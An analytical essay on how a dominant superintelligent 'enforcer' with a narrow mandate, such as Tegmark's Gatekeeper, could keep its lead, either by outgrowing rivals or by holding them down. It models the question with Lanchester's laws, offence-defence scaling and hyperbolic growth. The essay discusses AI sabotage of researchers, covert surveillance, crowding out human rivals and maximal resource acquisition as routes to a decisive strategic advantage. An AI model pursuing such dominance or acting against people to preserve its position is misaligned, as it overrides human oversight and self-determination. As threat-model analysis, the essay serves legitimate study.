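# Outgrowing rivals or holding them down: how a dominant AI could keep its lead

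## The limited enforcer and its two ways of staying ahead

Some proposals for living with very powerful AI would give one dominant system a single narrow job, such as stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival, and leave everything else to people. A system with that job has to stay stronger than whoever might resist or replace it. It can grow faster than everyone else, or it can restrain how much the others grow. The two methods place very different demands on the people who live alongside the system, and they differ in how much of the world the system ends up holding. Few authors have compared them directly, and most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

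### Superintelligence, singleton, decisive strategic advantage

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) uses Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field of interest. The definition is demanding because of its breadth, so a program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else falls well short.

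"Singleton" is a word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code could count if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. A singleton might also contain many independent human minds, as Bostrom (1998) noted in a mailing-list post.

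A government of the whole Earth, though, is not a singleton if independent space colonies are close enough to interfere with it. A challenger could develop in such a colony.

A decisive strategic advantage would let an agent impose a singleton. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He describes a case where a six-month head start produces one. Two projects each need a year to take an AI from human level to strong superintelligence. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort does. After this crossover, the rest takes only three months. The leading project therefore finishes three months before its competitor reaches the crossover, and Bostrom thinks it could use that interval to disable the competitor and make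 its lead permanent.

An actor with a large advantage may choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom suggests that it may have been in a position to dominate militarily during those years. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead offered the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes in nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might show less restraint, because a unified AI would not have to worry about betrayal by co-conspirators, and with a large enough technological lead a takeover would take little effort.

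### A singleton that mostly stays out of the way

Some singletons would exercise total rule, but the 2005 note also describes a much milder kind. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in their daily dealings. It would act as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions, for example by guaranteeing security or handling a few other minimal tasks of government. Within those conditions, people could pursue their own conflicting aims, much as the citizens of a liberal democracy do.

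Later in the same note, Bostrom says that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. He makes this remark separately from the earlier one, but together they describe an AI that goes unnoticed in ordinary life but is very noticeable to anyone whose research might one day threaten it.

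The Gatekeeper in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a version of this kind of AI with a more specific job. It is a superintelligence whose one goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Its builders would have to install this goal so that it survived the AI's self-improvement. The Gatekeeper would use the least intrusive surveillance available to monitor any human attempts to create a rival, and it would respond in steps. It might begin by spreading ideas in the culture about the virtues of human self-determination. If some researchers continued anyway, it could discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. Tegmark's example of discreet sabotage is nanotechnology that erases the researchers' memories of their progress.

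It is strange to call that minimal interference. "As little as necessary" limits how often and how visibly the Gatekeeper steps in, but it seems to put no firm limit on what the AI may do to a person when it does. The wider effects are also significant. In the summary of Tegmark's scenarios by Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, helper robots of slightly subhuman intelligence are everywhere and human-machine cyborgs exist, but technological progress is permanently blocked.

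Others would forbid slightly more outcomes. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Sebastian Hagen proposes an AI that lets human development continue normally except when it must prevent an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity or its prospects. If a secret project were building a hostile AI, he expects that the guardian AI would sabotage the project or contain the resulting AI. He says it could do this by interfering with hardware, without attacking anyone.

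The Gatekeeper, Hagen's guardian and Bostrom's machine can each be called an enforcer, a dominant superintelligent AI that carries out a mandate and must stay strong enough to do so. The mandate is minimal if it is to prevent a short list of outcomes and otherwise interfere as little as possible. A rival is any agent or coalition that could come to defeat, evade or replace the enforcer. Besides other AIs, a government with a large enough army of machines would be a rival, and so might a group of colonists who moved out of range.

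### Why keep the mandate narrow

One attraction of a short list is that it leaves most decisions with whoever made them before. Tegmark introduces the Gatekeeper as a fix for a society in which people run their own affairs but technology keeps drifting towards superintelligence. He suggests that if the Gatekeeper blocked this drift, people might stay in charge more or less indefinitely. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* similarly says that a singleton need not micromanage its domain and could allow many forms of organisation within strict limits, though it also warns that a singleton could restrict personal freedoms.

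The other attraction of a minimal mandate is that it should limit the damage if the AI is built badly. Bostrom's 2005 note lists several things that can correct a state that adopts a ruinous economic system today. Competitors may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, better technology may filter in from abroad, and more successful neighbours may inspire reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it, so "all the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom puts it. But if the AI decides only whether anyone may build a superintelligence, a mistake in its values about art, family life or the distribution of wealth has no obvious way to affect the world, and the societies under it can go on correcting one another. This is an inference from Bostrom's list, although he comes close to it when he says that a good singleton might deliberately keep up an internal ecology of different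 societies.

A limited mandate protects against mistakes in the AI's values only if the AI keeps to that mandate. If its values are mistaken and it has no intention of respecting the limits, it is effectively a singleton with bad values.

Narrowness also has drawbacks. Tegmark's imagined critics complain that the Gatekeeper would permanently curtail humanity's potential. If spreading life through the cosmos turned out to need a superintelligence's help, people might never leave the Solar System. The Gatekeeper would also stand by while people caused great suffering or drove themselves extinct, since preventing these is not on its list. Tegmark responds to that complaint with his next scenario, the "protector god", an AI that looks after human happiness while staying hidden. He compares it to researcher Ben Goertzel's "Nanny AI", except for the hiding. Adding items to the enforcer's list gives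 people more protection but weakens the insurance that a short list provides.

### What the mandate leaves open

A minimal mandate defines what the enforcer may do, but it can't define how strong the enforcer has to be, because that depends on how powerful other people are. It takes little strength to stop a project in a university basement, but far more to stop the same project when its owners control a planet's worth of industry and have their own AI advisers.

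Decisive strategic advantage is relative in the same way. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require a position that neither existing nor future attacks could overturn. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, as holding effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. By that definition, an enforcer could lose its advantage with all its machines intact if an opponent acquired a new move that it could not counter.

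One reply is that a narrow job needs less power. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, the commenter diegocaleiro suggests that a singleton might do nothing but hold back harmful evolutionary pressures, and that this would take less power than world domination. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that a singleton with so limited a capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. He was objecting to the idea about evolution, so his objection doesn't apply to a gatekeeper. Diegocaleiro's point still seems right for a gatekeeper, since an enforcer with one task can ignore everything unrelated to it, but it has to win whenever someone contests that task. Another commenter, TRIZ-Ingenieur, observed that even an AI built entirely around human values would need strongly egoistic traits to remain superior to later AIs.

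Tegmark mostly avoids the difficulty by assuming that his Gatekeeper has virtually unlimited access to technology. The American nuclear monopoly shows what can happen without that assumption. It ended in 1949 when the Soviet Union caught up, even though the United States had not become weaker since 1945.

### Outgrowing and holding down

Suppose an enforcer with 1,000 units of computing power shares a region of space with one settlement that has 1 unit. Suppose also that computing power is a fair measure of strength (a crude assumption), and that the enforcer can do its job reliably as long as it is at least a hundred times stronger than the settlement. The settlement means no harm, but it doubles its computing power every year. The figures are invented for illustration.

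If the enforcer does nothing, it has a little over three years. After three years the settlement has 8 units and the enforcer is still 125 times stronger. After four years the settlement has 16 units and the enforcer is about 62 times stronger. The settlement overtakes the enforcer in the tenth year.

Outgrowing means keeping the lead by expanding faster than rivals, without limiting their growth. The enforcer would have to double its computing power every year to preserve its initial thousandfold lead, and grow faster still to widen it. It would need about a million units after ten years and about a billion after twenty. Even if it let the lead shrink to the hundredfold minimum, it would need roughly 105 million units in the twentieth year, over a hundred thousand times what it started with. The settlers, meanwhile, can build whatever they like, and may not notice the enforcer unless they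 see what it has been doing with the nearby asteroids.

Holding rivals down means keeping the lead by limiting what they may build, own, learn or become. The enforcer stays at 1,000 units and forbids the settlement to go above 10, a ceiling the settlers reach during the fourth year. From then on the enforcer needs no more hardware to keep its lead, but it must know about every computer in the settlement, including any the settlers want to hide, and have the means to enforce the ceiling. Instead of limiting computing power, it might ban a class of program or keep one dangerous technique secret. It might also only slow the settlement down. If the settlers could double just once a decade, they would take about 33 years to reach the ceiling, and if the enforcer wanted to continue the arrangement past that point, it could keep pace by doubling once a decade itself.

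Most descriptions of a limited enforcer have it keep its lead by holding rivals down. The Gatekeeper does this by design, since it exists to prevent another superintelligence, which is also the rival it has to fear. Hagen's guardian could face a rival it does not exist to prevent. A peaceful settlement that grows too strong to police is not an existential catastrophe, so restraining it would need its own justification. In Tegmark's account, even the gentle protector god might limit human technological progress so that its own technology stays far enough ahead to remain hidden. Bostrom notes in his book that a sufficiently dominant leader might be able to stop information leaking from its research or sabotage its competitors' efforts.

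The fullest treatment of outgrowing is about countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively towards other countries or breaking any international norm. Avoiding aggression is much of the appeal for a limited enforcer too, since an AI told to leave people alone would seem to follow that instruction better by expanding elsewhere than by inspecting everyone's computers.

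The worry is that the enforcer's expansion might never stop on its own. An enforcer cannot be sure how fast the settlement will grow next century, or whether a rival is growing where it cannot see, and a rival may later use whatever it leaves unclaimed. Its safest course might therefore be maximal acquisition, which means taking resources as fast and as completely as physical limits allow. Forethought's analysis includes a version of the first step, in which a country gets ahead by seizing unclaimed resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes. An AI built to interfere as little as possible could then end up owning almost everything. In the 2005 note, Bostrom cautions against assuming that a singleton must share the tendency of large human bureaucracies to expand their own powers. But even an enforcer without that tendency might take everything if that were the only way to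 be sure of doing its job.

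## How large a lead does enforcement need?

In the settlement example, the enforcer had one neighbour, and both sides used the same machines. With many neighbours and unequal technology, an enforcer can have a lead in four senses: it holds a large share of all resources, it is many times stronger than its strongest rival, it is months or years ahead in technology, or it can win a particular confrontation.

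### Leads that come apart

Suppose an enforcer holds 40 of the 100 units of resources in a region, and sixty settlements hold one unit each. The enforcer has less than half of the resources, but it is forty times as large as any rival. If the settlements merge into two federations of 30 units each, no one has gained resources and the enforcer's share is still 40%, but it is now only a third larger than its strongest rival.

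The value of a head start depends on what the leader can do before it runs out. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft about whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several. In their model, the first capable AI prepares an attack, and a second AI starts later and prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the lag plus the time needed to prepare the defence. If the unit of time is a day, a leader with a lag of about 60 days almost certainly wins when attacks take about 6 days and defences about 3. With a lag of 15 days and attacks that take 30, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%.

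Bostrom's six-month head start becomes a widening gap in capability because progress accelerates. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model, the acceleration makes no difference because the outcome doesn't depend on how strong the two sides are when the attack comes. They leave open whether their model or Bostrom's account is closer to the truth. If their model is closer, an enforcer mostly needs to notice rivals early and act quickly, and extra resources help only if they speed this up.

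Better technology doesn't guarantee enough overall power. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith notes that a developer could learn to use superintelligence safely but still have too little power, relative to more reckless actors, to prevent an imminent disaster.

A side can win a confrontation without being stronger everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Allied disinformation forced the German army to spread its troops over many plausible landing sites, so the Allies outnumbered the defenders on the beaches they chose.

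IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a group with a small lead in AI could widen it quickly by automating AI research, then use it to interfere with its adversaries' projects and to build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. But building these advantages takes time, and an enforcer that has only a head start in AI must finish before its rivals catch up.

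### The share an enforcer must hold

A simple model with invented numbers shows how technology and resources trade off. Let E be the enforcer's resources and R the resources of all its rivals together. Let q be the enforcer's advantage per unit of resources, so that at q = 5 one of its machines is worth five of theirs. Let m be the enforcement margin, which is how many times stronger than its rivals the enforcer must be to carry out its mandate reliably. The enforcer is strong enough when

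qE ≥ mR

Dividing both sides by q gives E ≥ (m/q)R. The enforcer's share of all resources, E/(E + R), must therefore be at least

m/(m + q)

With a margin of 2, an enforcer whose machines are twenty times as good as everyone else's (q = 20) needs 9% of all resources. It needs 29% at q = 5 and 67% at q = 1, where everyone's technology is equally good.

So an enforcer with far better technology needs only a small share of resources. Its position gets worse as rivals copy or rediscover what it knows, even if they acquire nothing else. An enforcer with 10% of all resources is safe at q = 20 but not once q drops below 18. If q fell from 20 to 1 while its rivals' resources stayed the same, this enforcer would need eighteen times its original resources to be safe.

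The required share depends heavily on the margin m, which the mandate alone doesn't determine. Winning a war takes a smaller margin than stopping every violation before it does harm. In the settlement example, a hundredfold margin with equal technology on both sides requires 99% of all resources. Uncertainty about what rivals own also raises the margin. If the enforcer may have missed half of their resources, it has to plan for a margin of 4 to be sure of 2, which at q = 20 raises its required share from 9% to 17%.

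### When numbers count for more than quality

In the formula, quality can replace quantity at a fixed rate. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out when that is reasonable. If soldiers fight with spears, each can face only one opponent at a time, so an army's strength is its numbers multiplied by the quality of its soldiers. This is Lanchester's linear law, and it has the same form as the condition above.

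With guns, many soldiers can fire at the same target. A larger force then benefits twice, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Suppose the enforcer has E units and the rivals have R, and each enforcer unit destroys q rival units in the time a rival unit takes to destroy one enforcer unit. The rivals then lose units at the rate qE, and the enforcer loses them at the rate R. This means qE² and R² shrink at the same speed, so the difference between them stays constant during the battle. If qE² is larger at the start, the enforcer will have units left at the end, and if R² is larger, the rivals will.

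This is the square law. Strength grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to quality, so units twenty times as good make up for being outnumbered about 4.5 to one. The enforcer's condition becomes qE² ≥ mR², and its required share becomes √m/(√m + √q). With a margin of 2, the two laws compare as follows.

| Enforcer's advantage per unit (q) | Share needed, linear law | Share needed, square law |
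|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 24% |
| 5 | 29% | 39% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 59% |

Under the square law, enforcement is harder for a small, advanced enforcer and easier for a large one with no technical edge. The share an enforcer needs still rises as others catch up, but less steeply.

Neither law describes every fight. The square law assumes that all units are in action and that losses build up gradually, so it fails for nuclear weapons and for a surprise strike that ends the battle at once. Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, which would make the share about 18% at q = 20. A superintelligent enforcer would presumably prefer a surprise strike to a long exchange of fire, so the square law is more useful for checking the simple formula than for forecasting. The check shows that the 9% figure is sensitive to the choice of law.

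### Which rivals count

R adds up all rivals as though they would fight side by side. Under the square law, ten equal rivals who fight the enforcer one after another have a tenth of the strength they would have together, because each contributes only a hundredth of it. At q = 1, fighting them one at a time lowers the share the enforcer needs from 59% to 31%.

Rivals might not manage to combine against the enforcer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein borrow from the political scientist James Fearon two reasons why rational parties may fail to strike a bargain that would benefit them all. They may gain by misrepresenting their strength, and they may be unable to trust one another to keep the deal. Fearon's reasons explain why enemies fight, but they would also make it hard to form an alliance against the enforcer, since each member would have to reveal what it had and risk fighting alone. Rivals would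 also have little reason to combine against an enforcer that rarely bothered them. Still, it would be rash to rely on them staying apart, because a merger like the one between the settlements could happen faster than the enforcer could grow.

Many separate rivals can also be harder to deal with than one. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's version with several AIs, an attacker that wants to be the only power left has to divide its effort among its opponents and beat each one before that opponent's defence is ready. An enforcer that only needs to stop rivals that break its rules avoids most of this burden, at least until many of them do so at once.

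It is less obvious whether ordinary people belong in R at all. In earlier notes, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith finds it plausible but not clearly true that only another superintelligent AI agent can stop a superintelligent AI agent from having a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligence that suddenly appeared today might well be able to take over, though he doubts that even this is certain. But the world may be much better prepared by the time anyone builds one.

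If the claim is true, human industry poses little threat to the enforcer. Suppose people own 900 units of resources and the enforcer is a thousand times as effective per unit, while a rival superintelligence owns 10 units and is as effective as the enforcer. Under the linear law, the people's 900 units are equivalent to 0.9 of the enforcer's units, and the rival's 10 units are equivalent to 10. The enforcer could let the human economy grow a lot as long as nobody built a second superintelligence, which is roughly how Tegmark's Gatekeeper operates. If the claim is false, many people with weaker AIs could be a serious rival, and the enforcer would have to keep pace with their economy as well.

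One argument against the claim is that a large enough group of agents can do whatever a slightly more intelligent agent can do, so by repeating this step, a huge crowd of modest intelligences should match a superintelligence. The discussion under *How might we solve the alignment problem?* answers with an analogy from weightlifting. Enough four-year-olds can lift whatever a five-year-old can, and enough five-year-olds can lift whatever a six-year-old can, but it doesn't follow that enough four-year-olds could lift a world-record weight, because only so many children fit around the bar. The analogy defeats the argument from small steps, but it doesn't show that a crowd would fail to stop a superintelligence. In tasks where crowds do fail, no finite q describes the enforcer's advantage, because giving the weaker side more resources doesn't help.

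### Attack and defence at different scales

The margin also depends on who has to attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. By an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. An enforcer that has to break into a fortified laboratory would need to include a similar factor in m. If it only had to shield people from one another's attacks, it would be the defender, and the ratio would favour it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm, and similarly finds that deterring attack takes few arms when defence has a large advantage.

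Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio of attack spending to defence spending needed for an attack to succeed is not constant. In their model of an invasion, if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the amount it must spend to overcome $2 million is not $6 million. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and each point has room for only so many troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points.

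In their sample case, the defender spreads its forces evenly over ten points, and the required local superiority is two to one. One unit is the largest force that fits at a single point. If each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. If each has three, 1.2 units do. If each has five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at any of them. A larger army would then let the attacker strike at more points, but it would not help, because the defender's half unit at each point would wear down the single unit that fits there.

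Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking behaves similarly. A program contains ten undiscovered flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. When each has found one, the attacker has, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. That figure peaks at 2.5 when each has found five, and falls to zero when each has found all ten. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, because growth on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They find that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions, although the defender never finds all the flaws if new ones appear faster than it can find them.

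This is a serious problem for the strategy of outgrowing rivals. An enforcer may keep the same ratio of resources to its rivals and still lose the ability to stop a dangerous project inside their territory, because the rivals have become rich enough to defend every way in. After that, more resources of the same kind would not help, and the enforcer would need a new method of attack. The enforcer can protect its own machines in the same way, so both sides could end up secure at home. That outcome would be peaceful, but the enforcer would have failed if its mandate requires it to stop what the other side is building.

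Missiles seem to behave differently. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, each interceptor has a fixed chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at. Suppose the chance is 90% and every missile that gets past hits its target. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, while 1,000 against 1,000 produce a hundred. To keep the average at one hit against 1,000 missiles, the defender needs three interceptors per missile. An enforcer that must let almost nothing through therefore needs more interceptors per missile as its rivals' arsenals grow, so growing as fast as they do isn't enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a solid wall of interceptors would solve the problem, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think coordinated drones might manage it, but regard this as far from certain.

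It is unclear from history which pattern will dominate. Some argue that the offense-defense balance is stable because deaths from conflict show no long-run trend, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that these deaths do not measure the balance.

### Distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a country can use less of its strength the farther away it fights, a decline known as the loss-of-strength gradient. Distance therefore reduces q in the simple formula. If only a tenth of the enforcer's strength reaches a remote settlement, an advantage of 20 falls to 2, and the required share rises from 9% to 50%. Boulding noted that forward bases reduce the loss, and that aircraft and missiles had already made it less important on Earth.

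In space, the enforcer's lead must also cover travel time. If its fleet needs twenty years to reach a colony that can prepare its defenses in five, a ten-year technological head start is too short. The enforcer could station machines beside every colony in advance, but that would make it much more visible to the people it was supposed to leave alone.

An enforcer also needs a larger share if it has to spread its forces out. Suppose it must guard a hundred sites and cannot move forces between them in time, while its rivals can all strike together at one of them. It then needs the full margin at every site. With q = 20 and m = 2, its required share rises from 9% to 91%. If it knew in advance which site the rivals would attack, 9% would again be enough, so good information about rivals can replace a great deal of hardware.

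### The small rival with a catastrophic weapon

Everything so far assumes that a rival has to be strong to be dangerous. Suppose instead that a dozen people with a rented laboratory can make a pathogen that would kill most of humanity. They have almost none of the world's resources, and the enforcer would win any fight with them that it knew about, but they could kill most of humanity with a single release, without winning a fight.

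The enforcer might easily survive a catastrophe, with copies of its software in many places, but it would still have failed if its mandate was to prevent one.

If ten such groups make an attempt over a century and the enforcer has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is still almost 10%. Doubling the enforcer's factories doesn't lower that chance unless the new factories help it find the groups or protect their victims.

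Greater resources would sometimes be enough. A very rich enforcer could put air filters in every building and keep vaccine plants ready everywhere, much as the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model covers every point on the front. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, and it is an open question whether anyone could achieve such coverage against a disease designed to evade it. Deterrence might also stop some groups, but only those that fear punishment and expect the enforcer to identify them. If a weapon has no adequate defence and the people who hold it cannot be deterred, outgrowing them fails however large the enforcer becomes. The enforcer has to keep such people from getting the weapon by limiting what they may learn, buy or build.

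## Outgrowing: when faster growth widens a lead

Rivals without a catastrophic weapon become dangerous only by becoming strong. An enforcer can deal with them by outgrowing them, as long as growth doesn't erode its lead. That depends on how fast each side grows, and especially on whether being larger makes a party grow faster.

### The arithmetic of relative growth

If a leader and its rival both grow by 10% a year, the ratio of the leader's size to its rival's stays the same. The absolute gap widens, but the enforcement margin is a ratio, so the leader is no safer. A small difference in growth rates changes the ratio slowly. If the leader grows at 10% a year and its rival at 8%, the ratio rises by about 1.9% a year and doubles in about 38 years. If the rates are swapped, it halves in the same time.

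The larger party widens its relative lead only while its percentage growth rate is higher. Its rate might be higher because it invests better, but size itself can also raise the rate. In a simple model, a party of size Y grows by kYʳ per year, where k is a constant and r sets how strongly growth depends on size.

If r is 1, growth is exponential, and parties with the same k keep the same ratio. If r is below 1, a party's percentage growth rate falls as it gets larger, so the ratio moves toward 1. For example, if r is ½ and a leader starts with 100 units to a rival's 25, the rival has 225 by the time the leader has 400, and the fourfold lead has shrunk to less than twofold.

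If r is 2, the percentage growth rate is proportional to size. This produces hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting size and t is the time in years. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator approaches zero and the size grows without limit, which happens sooner for the larger party. The table uses invented starting sizes of 60 and 40, with k = 1/6000 per year.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate | Ratio |
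|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1% | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 10% | 1.7% | 6 |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 100% | 2% | 51 |

The rival's growth speeds up throughout, yet it still falls too far behind to catch up. But nearly all of the widening happens at the end. If the leader were an enforcer that needed to be a hundred times as strong as its rival, it would reach that margin only about six months before the asymptote, after ninety years of being at most six times as strong. Hyperbolic growth is therefore much better at enlarging an adequate lead than at creating one.

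Accelerating growth doesn't widen a lead by itself, either. If two parties both grow by 10% one year, 20% the next and 30% the year after, because both use the same improving technology, the ratio between them stays the same. The leader pulls away only if its growth rate rises with its own size.

### Why AI might make larger economies grow faster

The researcher Tom Davidson describes his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world as "speculative and tentative". He writes about countries and, more briefly, companies, and he leaves aside whether others would use force to stop the leader. He calls his main argument the Superexponential Growth Argument. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger, and hyperbolic growth is one example.

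Davidson begins by noting that countries' output has recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same steady rate, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change this. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy a larger workforce in the same way. In Davidson's scenario, AI and robots can do both cognitive and physical work, so the country can spend output on more labour, which then produces more output. On its own, this loop might give only exponential growth, since doubling the robots and machines would roughly double output. But a larger economy can also do more research, which raises what each robot produces. Davidson argues that the new loop, combined with the loops economies already have, makes the growth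 rate rise continuously. He also says most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

If each country's growth depends only on its own output, the country with the largest economy grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99% of world output. For this to happen, output would have to start doubling every couple of years. Davidson finds it plausible that at the limits of technology, cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks.

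### Why a leader needs more than half

However, Davidson thinks two countries that trade extensively behave more like one large economy than like two separate ones, so the larger trading bloc grows faster, whatever the size of its members. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it.

A country with more than half of world output doesn't have this problem, because it is larger than any bloc the others can form. It could stop trading with them and still pull ahead. It could also threaten to do so when bargaining, and accept only trades that leave it able to outgrow everyone else.

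As evidence that a country could get past half of world output, Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He says a similar rise during the transition to AI would take the United States to about 70%. This figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of 73%. The rise can't apply directly to the American share, which is now 25%, because eight times that is 200%.

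The British case shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share of world output. It doesn't show that a leader can get past half, since Britain started from a small share and never came close. It is also a single case, and the countries that industrialised later could learn from it. Davidson describes a less demanding route that starts with the United States and its allies, which together already have more than half of world output, but this route depends on the alliance holding together.

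### The price of breaking off trade

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson's main example is semiconductors, because essential steps in their production take place in different countries. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could make more advanced chips.

He imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output by two-thirds. A leader with more than half of total output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and could still outgrow the rest. It might instead withdraw gradually, so that its output grows more slowly for a while but never falls. Or it might use the threat of a break to negotiate a deal that avoids the loss and still lets it pull ahead.

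Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss because fast growth would soon repair it. Recovering from a threefold fall in output takes about 1.6 doublings. That is 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, 19 months if it doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week.

Those recovery times assume that growth continues at its old pace after the break. If growth depends on size, a smaller economy also grows more slowly. In the hyperbolic example, a leader that shrinks by two thirds, from 60 units to 20, needs 200 years to recover, while a leader that drops from 6,000 to 2,000 needs two years. Because recovery takes so much longer after an early break, a leader with a secure majority would do better to keep trading and break away late.

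The argument also assumes that each side loses about the same share of its output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the others produce 40. If the break divides the leader's output by three but the others' by only one and a half, the leader is left with 20 units and the others with about 27, so the leader loses its majority by cutting them off.

### Whether the winners would turn on one another

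In a further objection, Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control 1% of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. Twenty-six of the winners could then outgrow the remaining twenty-five, and if this continued for seven rounds in total, only two of the original hundred would be left. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc, because they would have a good chance of being outgrown next.

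Davidson has four replies. The members might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite them, and they might reasonably think that no smaller group would have an equally strong reason to break away. They might use AI to make credible commitments never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop one part of its economy from outgrowing the rest. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

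The reply about government applies especially well to an enforcer, since one AI with one goal has no members who might leave. It applies less well if the enforcer runs as many copies, spread over great distances, whose goals could diverge.

The enforcer's rivals do face the precedent problem. If they together produced more than half of the world's output, they could outgrow the enforcer by trading with one another and not with it. But each would have to worry about what the others would do once the enforcer no longer mattered. This is an inference from Davidson's example. The worry protects the enforcer only to a limited extent, because rivals who expect it to take over everything might see one another as the smaller risk.

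### One AI in place of a country

A company resembles an enforcer more closely than a country does. Davidson thinks a company is more likely than a country to be well coordinated, and so more likely to make only trades that help it outgrow the world. Companies within a country compete to sell abroad, and a government that wanted to preserve its lead would struggle to stop them from spreading the country's technology. A single company or AI avoids much of that internal competition.

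In Davidson's scenario, a company first gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It still needs factories, robots and power plants, which other people own. Davidson values the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before someone else catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion and overtakes everyone else.

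If its capital instead doubles once a year, $1 trillion grows to about $1.7 trillion in nine months. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of roughly a year just after AGI, so he would bet against the company. In a later edit, he says the relevant AI is the more capable one that would exist after a rapid burst of software progress. This makes the scenario more plausible to him, but he still thinks it unlikely. The company would also have to avoid government intervention throughout, and a government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

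An enforcer that is relying on growth to become strong enough to defend itself has the same reason to fear intervention as the company, unlike one that is already strong enough.

The requirement to have more than half carries over too, but here it means more than half of the world's capacity for growth. The enforcer with 9% of all resources and machines twenty times as good as everyone else's is effectively about twice as large as all its rivals combined, which gives it two thirds of the effective total. If its machines are also twenty times as good at building factories and doing research, it has the majority it needs. If it is ahead only in weapons and surveillance, its share of the capacity for growth is still 9%, and the rest of the world could outgrow it, though for the moment it could still win any fight.

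### Fast growth without an asymptote

The hyperbolic formula eventually gives an infinite value, and nothing real becomes infinitely large, so economists who use such formulas treat them as descriptions of a limited period. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper about AI research, shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, even if nothing limits the final level.

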